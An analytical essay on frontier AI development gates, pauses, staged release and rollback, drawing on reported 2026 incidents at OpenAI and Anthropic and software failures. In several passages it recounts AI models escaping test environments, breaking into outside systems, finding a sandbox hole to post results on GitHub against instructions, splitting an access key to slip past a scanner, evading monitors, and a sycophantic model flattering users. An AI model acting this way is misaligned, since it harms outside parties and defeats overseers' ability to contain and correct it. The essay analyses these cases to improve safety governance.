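Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers legislation. In June 2026, he called for rules under which the release of a model that failed high safety standards would be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he goes further and proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development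 by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

Some people doubt that the companies are sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's call in June for a way to slow down wasn't genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". This suspicion is reasonable because a company gains goodwill from proposing a limit that never takes effect. But the two-company example shows that a company can sincerely want a shared pause and still refuse to pause alone.

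Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models can look like such an agreement.

Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, may be partly a response to this risk. Companies can usually make the same decision legally if they do so independently, but a court can treat coordinated announcements as evidence of an agreement. Individual limits are the safest design legally but also the weakest, because a company that sets its own limit can change it, as Anthropic did.

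A law would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same statute aren't making a deal with each other. It could also name the inspector and set the fine. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But legislation is slow. If a bill took two years to pass and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would by then handle tasks about a hundred times as long as when the bill was introduced. Legislators would do better to fix the inspector, the penalty and the duty to present evidence in the law, and let a regulator update the thresholds.

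## Where the gates must stand: risks that begin before release

Most unreleased software is harmless to outsiders, so the gate before release usually matters most. If a payroll system in testing gets every wage wrong, for example, no employee is paid the wrong amount. An AI developer can safely train and test models without gates, and save its strictest review for the finished model, only if an unreleased model can't hurt anyone outside the company.

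### Unreleased software that did harm

Even ordinary software sometimes causes harm before its developer releases it. In March 2018, a self-driving car running unreleased software that Uber was testing on a public road in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. A month later, that tool helped the malicious program WannaCry spread around the world and disrupt hospitals in England.

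The payroll system can't affect anything outside the test, and a thief would gain little by stealing it. Its testers could easily remove the first protection, for instance by connecting the system to the company's real bank account, and a trial run might then pay 4,000 people twice. A frontier model can lack both protections months before its release.

### How a model can do harm before release

During pretraining, a model only predicts text, so the main danger is that someone steals it. During reinforcement learning, it starts to act: it writes and runs code, uses tools, and tries millions of ways to reach a goal. OpenAI considered reinforcement learning runs and its own staff's use of frontier models its riskiest work, because both can give a capable model access to sensitive systems and networks.

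The number of attempts matters as much as the model's habits. Suppose a training run includes 20 million attempts at tasks, and one attempt in 10 million turns into an attack on some outside system. The chance of at least one attack is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

A safety test of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly find nothing wrong with this model. If the developer isolates the run well enough to stop 99% of such attacks, the chance that one gets through falls to about 2%.

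A model may be more dangerous during testing than as a released product. To find out the most it can do, testers often switch off the safeguards used in the product and then give it their hardest attack tasks. OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the most serious incident of July 2026, which happened during a test.

Internal use comes next, when staff let the model work on the company's code and perhaps on its successor. Few staff intend harm, but a model with wide permissions can do damage without being told to.

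### Astra, from July to September 2026

In the July incident, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a safer way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work item by item.

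On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

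Being unable to rule out that a model meets a risk threshold is a good trigger for a gate. After OpenAI reached that point with Astra, it took another 25 days to announce that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before tightening security, one of the most capable hacking systems in existence would have remained under the old rules for those weeks.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety research given priority. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

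The same post reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every text fragment and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computation. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the 20% applies only to monitored work, not to all the computation OpenAI uses to run models internally. If half of that work is monitored, monitoring adds 10% overall. But a team that has to fit the monitoring onto its existing chips would need about 36 days for 30 days of monitored work, so a schedule that leaves out monitoring will be too short.

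OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something worrying. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default when nobody is sure is sensible, but an hour is a long time for a model that can run thousands of commands in it.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, with more limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

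Approval came less than four weeks after the first warning, which is very quick compared with the nine-month safeguard lead time in the earlier examples. The published evidence fits two explanations. OpenAI may have already built much of what it needed. It had treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February and had strengthened its protections with every launch since, so Astra needed additions to a working system. Less reassuringly, OpenAI may have wanted to release Astra and set a standard it could soon meet.

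### What the incident caused, and what the finding caused

OpenAI seems to have paused training before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the discovery of a dangerous ability probably did not prompt the pause. OpenAI's post of 18 August treats the two-week pause as over, which would mean that it began by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that OpenAI staff had said at a security conference that week, before the announcement about Astra, that the company was slowing its testing to improve security.

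OpenAI's explanations vary. On 18 August it presented the slowdown as a response to both developments and to fast progress in its research, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that after the incident it had paused certain training to harden its training systems. Most likely, the incident started the pause and the finding about Astra raised the standard for what came after it.

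The finding clearly caused some of the changes. OpenAI had already decided to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The finding also led to the strictest security rules for Astra and the halt to Astra work that didn't meet them.

The large run is harder to classify. Sam Altman told Heath that OpenAI was holding it while studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend. Misalignment is a third reason for delay, and would justify one even if the model couldn't hack anything and the test environment were perfectly secure.

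The two causes need different gates. A capability finding is a foreseen event, and the Preparedness Framework already included a response to it. Fortune describes that response as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level while OpenAI works out further protections. The framework's general rule calls for sufficient safeguards during development, so work could continue if those safeguards already existed.

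In the Hugging Face incident, containment failed during the test itself. A gate that depends on a test's result can't prevent harm caused by running the test.

### A second pause

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that the company had meant to block. OpenAI's monitoring detected the access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, when it had finished its investigation and strengthened its protections. These details come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

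In August, OpenAI had described network controls designed so that no single break-in would be enough to put a model on the internet. A model still reached the internet only 23 days after the large run restarted. Monitoring caught the problem. A company that relied on isolation alone might have found out much later, or from somebody else.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. It concedes that this can't guarantee containment of more capable models. It also relies less on staff reacting in time than it did. A run pauses automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the real internet. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and frontier research runs stop if that system breaks down. Stopping runs when the control system fails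 is the most important feature to copy, because otherwise a fault there would leave a run going with nobody able to stop it.

### Arguing that a training run is safe

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September, during the second pause. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about deployment, so they normally concern a system about to enter use.

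A safety case for training has to deal with a model that doesn't fully exist yet. It can't describe the finished model's behaviour, so it has to argue that the run will stay safe across the range of models it might produce. OpenAI's guidelines divide this argument into alignment, containment and monitoring. A simplified version is

chance of harm = P(model tries) × P(it gets out, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it, if it gets out)

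Suppose these three probabilities are 10%, 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.05%, or one run in 2,000. If someone then discovers a flaw that makes the containment useless, the second probability becomes 100% and the risk rises to 1%, twenty times as high. The guidelines therefore call for a plan to pause every affected run at once when a new problem undermines the case.

The figures also depend on each other. A model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to hide from the monitors. If an escaped model has an 80% chance of not being stopped, the risk is 0.4% even though every other layer works as before. A good safety case has to consider how one very capable model would affect all three layers together.

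*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives more detail on who decides whether a training run goes ahead. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

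Giving each reviewer a veto makes the company more likely to stop a run whose safety case is flawed. Suppose the case has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of spotting it. The company stops the run 87.5% of the time if one veto is enough, but only 50% of the time if stopping takes two votes out of three. Vetoes can also block sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound case in ten, independently of the others, about 27% of sound runs will face at least one veto.

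Real reviewers aren't independent. They work for the same company, may own shares in it, and read the same evidence. The dissenting report helps with the shared evidence by adding some from a person whose job was to disagree, but only outsiders can fix the other two problems.

### From research to staff use

In November, OpenAI began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to the public. The first review is the more interesting addition, because the company's product launches already had a gate.

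A payroll project has a similar step, when clerks try the new system alongside the old one. The project's manager mostly asks whether the clerks will find the new system useful. An AI developer also has to ask what the model could do with the permissions of the employees who use it. Those employees may have access to training code, customer data or the parameters of other models, so a model that is safe in a sealed research environment may not be safe on an engineer's laptop.

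Monitoring covers the time after the review. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools. Such monitoring reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, provided someone can withdraw the model quickly.

Gates may also need to cover more than the developer's own systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that in August Meta disclosed that a model still in development had broken into another organisation's system while an independent company was testing it. For safety purposes, a developer that gives an unreleased model to outside testers has already released it. The testers' environment therefore has to pass the same gate as the developer's own, and OpenAI's promise to recommend security controls to its testing partners was a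 step towards this.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused work in some training environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet.

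Some in the industry thought both companies had acted too late. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, stresses that no incident prompted the decision, unlike OpenAI's September pause. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff also moved to safety work.

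Just before pretraining is a good place for such a gate, because there is no model to steal yet and the team has no half-finished run it would be reluctant to abandon. But there is also no model to test, so the decision has to depend on whether the company's protections are ready for the strongest model the run might plausibly produce.

How much a company loses from the delay is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. During the delay, Anthropic can use its chips for experiments, customers or more reinforcement learning on a model it already has. If it left 100,000 chips idle for the six weeks instead, that would cost about $200 million at the earlier price of $4.8 million a day.

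The sharpest doubt about the announcement is that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. One commenter raised this question in a LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers to safety work, which would be an expensive way to make an ordinary schedule look like a pause. The doubt is fair, because Anthropic hadn't published the original start date. The replies make outright deception less likely, but they don't show how much of the six weeks is real delay.

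Heath suggested in August that a pause like OpenAI's would produce a strong market reaction at a listed company. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after it listed. One day's trading has many causes, but the rise weakens the excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

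As a second, experimental measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei has said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The wait slows progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, then

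delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast (s = 1.25), a 14-day wait delays the next model by about 3 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the next model by 12 to 18 days at the same speedup. As AI contributes more to research, s rises and the same wait causes a longer delay.

The wait may be more useful as time for testing. In the earlier example, where testers needed 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, a two-week wait would give them a 21% chance of finding it before the model began work on its successor. A 60-day wait would raise that chance to 63%, and a 90-day wait to 78%. Two weeks is a modest start, but it puts a gate at a point where few companies have had one, and a company can lengthen an existing wait more easily than introduce one during a race.

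### What ended each pause, and who could check

| Pause | How far the company had planned it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Improvised after an incident | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security bar, from 7 August | The framework required safeguards, but OpenAI was still setting the detailed bar | Moving each workload to a secure environment |
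| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run, to 28 August | Improvised | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Rules from August covered pausing a flagged activity, and OpenAI paused far more | An investigation and stronger protections |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run, November to at least January | Chosen without an incident, though its policy didn't require it | Still in force; Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory |

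The idea of stopping during development wasn't new. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause development as well as release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned evaluations during training as well as before and after release. Yet only one of the five pauses followed mainly from a threshold its company had published beforehand. OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach beyond its framework.

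In every case, the company decided whether its own protections were good enough to resume. Its stated reasons could also change. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. When it reported the restart, it mentioned only that new safety and security requirements were in place. It published encouraging results from alignment tests of Astra in the same post, but the run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI didn't explain in that post whether the tests provided the evidence it had wanted.

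Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, objects to how much the company decided alone around the July incident. It lists decisions that OpenAI's employees made, from how to supervise an unreleased model to how soon to resume after fixing only part of the problem. It argues that state attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI on such decisions, and that the nonprofit which controls the company on safety must answer for them. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The public can't tell from OpenAI's announcements whether that committee actively questioned the restart.

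Much of what went wrong in 2026 happened before release, a period that legal documents don't fully cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law, covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

Outsiders with access inside the company could do more. They could compare a pause with the schedule that existed before it and check whether the stated conditions were met when it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review their summer incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. A company would make such outsiders' work much easier by writing down, on the day a pause begins, which runs it covers, what evidence will end it, and who outside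 the company will see that evidence.

### Gates before the first dangerous step

These cases suggest placing a gate before each step that gives a model new power to do harm, such as its first use of tools, a test with the safeguards off, access to staff systems, or work on its successor. The release gate is still necessary because millions of users will try things no employee thought of, but it comes too late to protect a company like Hugging Face.

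A developer often has to test a model to learn how dangerous it is, but testing is one of the steps that needs a gate. The developer can solve this by preparing for the top of its forecast range. If a new model will probably find only simple security flaws but has a 5% chance of being able to break into well-protected systems, the first test needs an environment that could contain the stronger model. This will usually be more protection than the model needed, and the developer can relax it after seeing the results.

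## Small steps, gradual release and rollback

At a gate, a company decides whether to take the next step. It can also make the step smaller, so that a wrong decision does less damage. Software teams do this from the first weeks of programming until the last user receives a new version.

### Why small steps help

Suppose the payroll team works in short iterations, builds the overtime calculation first and shows it to three clerks after two weeks. The clerks notice that it assigns a whole night shift to the day the shift began. Correcting this takes an afternoon, because nothing else depends on the calculation yet. If the clerks had found the mistake a year later, it might have already affected tax, pensions and holiday pay.

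Small steps also make it easier to find the cause of a fault. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a serious fault, a release that combines 50 changes has about a 64% chance of containing at least one, and any of the 50 changes could be the cause. If the engineers release the changes one at a time, they will make just as many mistakes, but they will know which change to undo each time.

Small steps, gradual release and rollback assume that each step takes little work, that its effects show up soon, and that the team can reverse it. The payroll system meets these conditions until it pays somebody, because rolling back the software doesn't recover the money.

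### Gradual release in software

In a *canary release*, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its users, compares their error rates with everyone else's, and widens the release if the rates look normal. An *A/B test* assigns users to two versions at random to find out which works better. A *feature switch* is a setting that turns off one part of a program, so a team can disable a faulty overtime screen in seconds and leave the rest running.

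An *error budget* is an agreed amount of failure. Google's engineers popularised the idea, which starts from a reliability target:

error budget = 1 − target

If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly and receives 100 million a month, its error budget is 100,000 failed requests a month. While some of the budget remains, programmers can release new versions as they like. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service meets its target again. Google's engineers found that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system, so halting changes was a sensible response.

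The best evidence for trial releases comes from A/B tests, because users are assigned to versions at random. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved the measure each was meant to improve. The rest had no effect or made it worse.

Evidence for frequent small releases is weaker. In a 2019 survey by DORA, a research group at Google, the best teams released 208 times as often as the worst, and their changes failed a seventh as often. DORA sorted teams into groups using these same measures, which exaggerates the gap, and teams reported their own results. The result still counts against the belief that frequent releases must be less reliable.

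In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. In a gradual release, a first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 computers.

Rollback can go wrong too. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending orders by mistake. Engineers removed the new software from the other seven, which then began doing the same. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Teams should therefore practise rollbacks in advance.

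### Faults too rare for a trial

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in a trial of n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a trial of 100,000 sessions. The last column assumes 500 million sessions a week after full release.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance it appears in the trial | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Cases per week after full release |
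|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 3 million | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million | 50 |

For most software, missing the rarest fault is acceptable because the fifty people a week who encounter it see an error message and try again. But if the fault is that a model helps someone build a weapon, even one case may be unacceptable, and the company has only a 1% chance of seeing the fault beforehand.

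The formula also treats sessions as random draws, but attackers don't behave randomly. Suppose 50 of a company's 5 million users are determined attackers. A trial with 1% of users has only about a 40% chance of including any of them, and an attacker who knows about the trial may wait until it ends. Red teams can partly make up for this because they look for the fault on purpose.

Error budgets have a similar limit. A developer can sensibly set one for outages, slow answers, or harmless requests that its filters block by mistake, because these failures are frequent and fairly alike. A budget of one serious break-in a year would mean accepting that break-in in advance. Halting new releases is also too weak a response for a model, because users may find dangerous uses for a released version that hasn't changed. The developer would then have to restrict that version.

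### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished by the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

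The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use people's feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Small steps are therefore not enough if a team tests them separately and releases them together. Ten changes can be combined in more than a thousand ways, and no one can find the conflicts by reading a model the way they would read code.

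OpenAI tested the combined version, and the automatic tests generally gave good results. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over their impressions.

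A larger trial would not have helped. Flattery was common enough to show up in a small trial, but the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. Suppose 55% of users prefer the flattering version. With 400 users, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, which might have left OpenAI with some doubt. Increasing the trial to 40,000 users would have cut the margin to half a point and made the company more confident in wrongly favoring the flattering version.

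OpenAI said in its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had also focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up when told that a bad business plan is brilliant, and that rating stays in the data even if the user regrets the plan three months later.

OpenAI reversed the update fairly quickly. It watched the model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This worked like a partial feature switch and reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the first users had the faulty model for about five days.

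The release itself was less careful. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI expanded the update from its small trial to all of them in about a day. If it had paused at 5% of users until Sunday, the update would have reached about 25 million people, who would probably have complained just as strongly.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to try a model early and comment on it. It also concluded that no launch is small. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first report thin, but he compared the second to a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025), the account engineers write after a failure so that others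 can learn from it.

These changes address the fault OpenAI had just found. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is more valuable than the new sycophancy test, because testers may also notice the next problem that has no test. It depends on managers trusting the concerns of a few testers over favourable metrics, which they had not done in April. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it worrying that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

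The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept the old version, ran the model on its own servers and noticed the fault within days. It could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

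### Staff first, then customers

A developer can release a model to its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for long periods, which the company gave to a limited number of employees. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to speed up the training of a small language model and post the results only to the company's chat system. The task involved a public project whose own instructions said to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub.

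In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it had detected an access key. The model then split the key into two disguised pieces, which its program rejoined as it ran. Each step might have looked acceptable alone, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could miss the plan.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. After several weeks of renewed internal use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

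This is the best evidence so far that gradual release can work for a safety problem as well as for an unpopular personality. A small group found failures that the tests had missed, and OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model more widely. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and the replay covered only a small set of known failures.

Astra's release had two sets of stages, and those for ordinary use were very short. On 3 September 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders would get the model first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that Business and Pro customers began receiving it a day later. For the testers in the earlier example,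 who needed 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability, one extra day adds less than a 2% chance of finding it. Even so, TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered release frustrated users, and that Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. A company that waited a month at each stage would face much more pressure.

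OpenAI opened access for advanced cyber work more slowly, starting with a small group of alpha testers. More defenders would follow through Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends as a starting point for most of them. Its members can use frontier models to look for flaws, study malicious programs and check fixes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would not name the first testers but said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders can't tell from that phrase what result would have kept the group small.

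This arrangement limits some harms well. A stranger can't sign up and ask for a working attack, the company has fewer accounts to watch, and defenders get time to repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. But that time has to be long enough. If defenders need 60 days to repair a flaw and attackers get an equally good model after 30, attackers can exploit the flaw for the remaining 30 days.

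Vetting offers much less protection from theft, or from a model that acts against its user's wishes. An approved hospital can be the victim of such a model as easily as anyone else. To guard against such a model, OpenAI monitors all use of the released Astra with tools. If the monitor stops a task, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through a developer's own software ends.

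Monitoring has become harder, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the harder monitoring may not matter much yet. But a company learns from each release stage only what it can observe, so a model that hides its misbehaviour could pass through every stage undetected.

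Each expansion of access also adds people who can make mistakes. Suppose every approved organisation has a 1% chance per year that a thief takes over one of its accounts. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one takeover is about 18%, and with 200 it is about 87%. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. OpenAI says approved partners can also build its cyber models into products and services for their own customers. Wider access may well be worth the risk, because hospitals and water companies need the help. But OpenAI learns little about the 200th organisation from vetting 20 testers, so it needs to recheck its safeguards as the group grows.

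### Small steps in training

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model partway through training. If the hardware fails, the run restarts from the last one. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. A standard approximation for the best interval is

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Meta's Llama 3 run had an unplanned interruption about every 186 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the formula gives an interval of about 19 minutes between checkpoints. Checkpoints work very well for recovering from interruptions because, as in ordinary computing, the restored copy is exactly what it was before.

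Checkpoints are also useful when testers discover a dangerous ability. If a developer has kept 1,000 checkpoints and the ability appeared once and stayed, testers need about ten tests to find when it appeared, testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. Software engineers search for a faulty change in the same way, but once they find it, they can leave it out and keep the rest. In a training run, the "change" may just be more training, and if the developer continues from the earlier checkpoint with the same data and methods, the ability will probably return. Each checkpoint is also a copy of the model that someone could steal. OpenAI now encrypts its checkpoints for Astra and similar models.

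Testing after set increases in effective compute divides progress into steps. The steps may be small in computation and still large in ability. With effective compute growing thirtyfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 4.9 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow over that period by a factor of

2^(4.9 / 3.6) ≈ 2.6

If one model could finish a week of human work, the model at the next test could finish two and a half weeks of work. To limit that growth to 25%, the developer would have to test after every 1.4-fold increase, or about every five weeks. Anthropic once aimed to finish a round of testing and reach a decision in about a month, so its testers would be testing almost continuously. It would be more practical to run quick automatic tests often, and full tests when the results change.

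These are averages, and a capability jump departs from them. A developer could therefore base the size of its next step on how much ability changed in the last one. If scores on dangerous tasks rose faster than forecast, the next increase in computation should be smaller. This would stop a company from taking its usual fourfold step just after a warning, though it wouldn't prevent a surprise.

Developers can apply the same logic by doing smaller training runs before a large one, which can reveal a broken monitor or a badly chosen reward with less compute. In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study its model's behaviour and check its safeguards while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

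Small runs are less reliable for behaviour that depends on ability. OpenAI's earlier models also tried the task that ended on GitHub, but they gave up when the isolated environment stopped them. Someone who had tested the environment only with those models would have concluded it was secure. The later model kept trying for an hour and found a vulnerability. For containment, a small run can show that a protection fails, but a pass may only mean that the model wasn't persistent or skilled enough to break it.

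### What a company can't take back

Publishing a model's parameters, also called its weights, is the clearest irreversible step. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model, remove its refusals and pass on copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

A company can still publish a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse before publishing each larger one. It could not take back a version it had published, but it still controlled the larger ones it had not yet released. Releasing a model to selected users first is much riskier when those users receive the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

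Offering a model through the company's own servers first keeps the choice open. In the earlier example, releasing a model was worth 10 if it was safe and −20 if it was dangerous, with a 20% chance of danger, so publishing at once had an expected value of 4. Suppose six months of server access would reveal the danger three times in four. Waiting lowers the value of a safe model to 9, and a dangerous model does 2 units of damage before the company withdraws it. The expected value is then

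0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−20)) = 5.9

Waiting is better here even though it misses a quarter of the dangers. The advantage would disappear if server access revealed few of them, for instance because the worst misuse requires retraining the model.

If a model is stolen, rolling back the developer's own version doesn't affect the stolen copy, so the developer has to protect the model before any theft. This includes old models that it keeps available for rollback.

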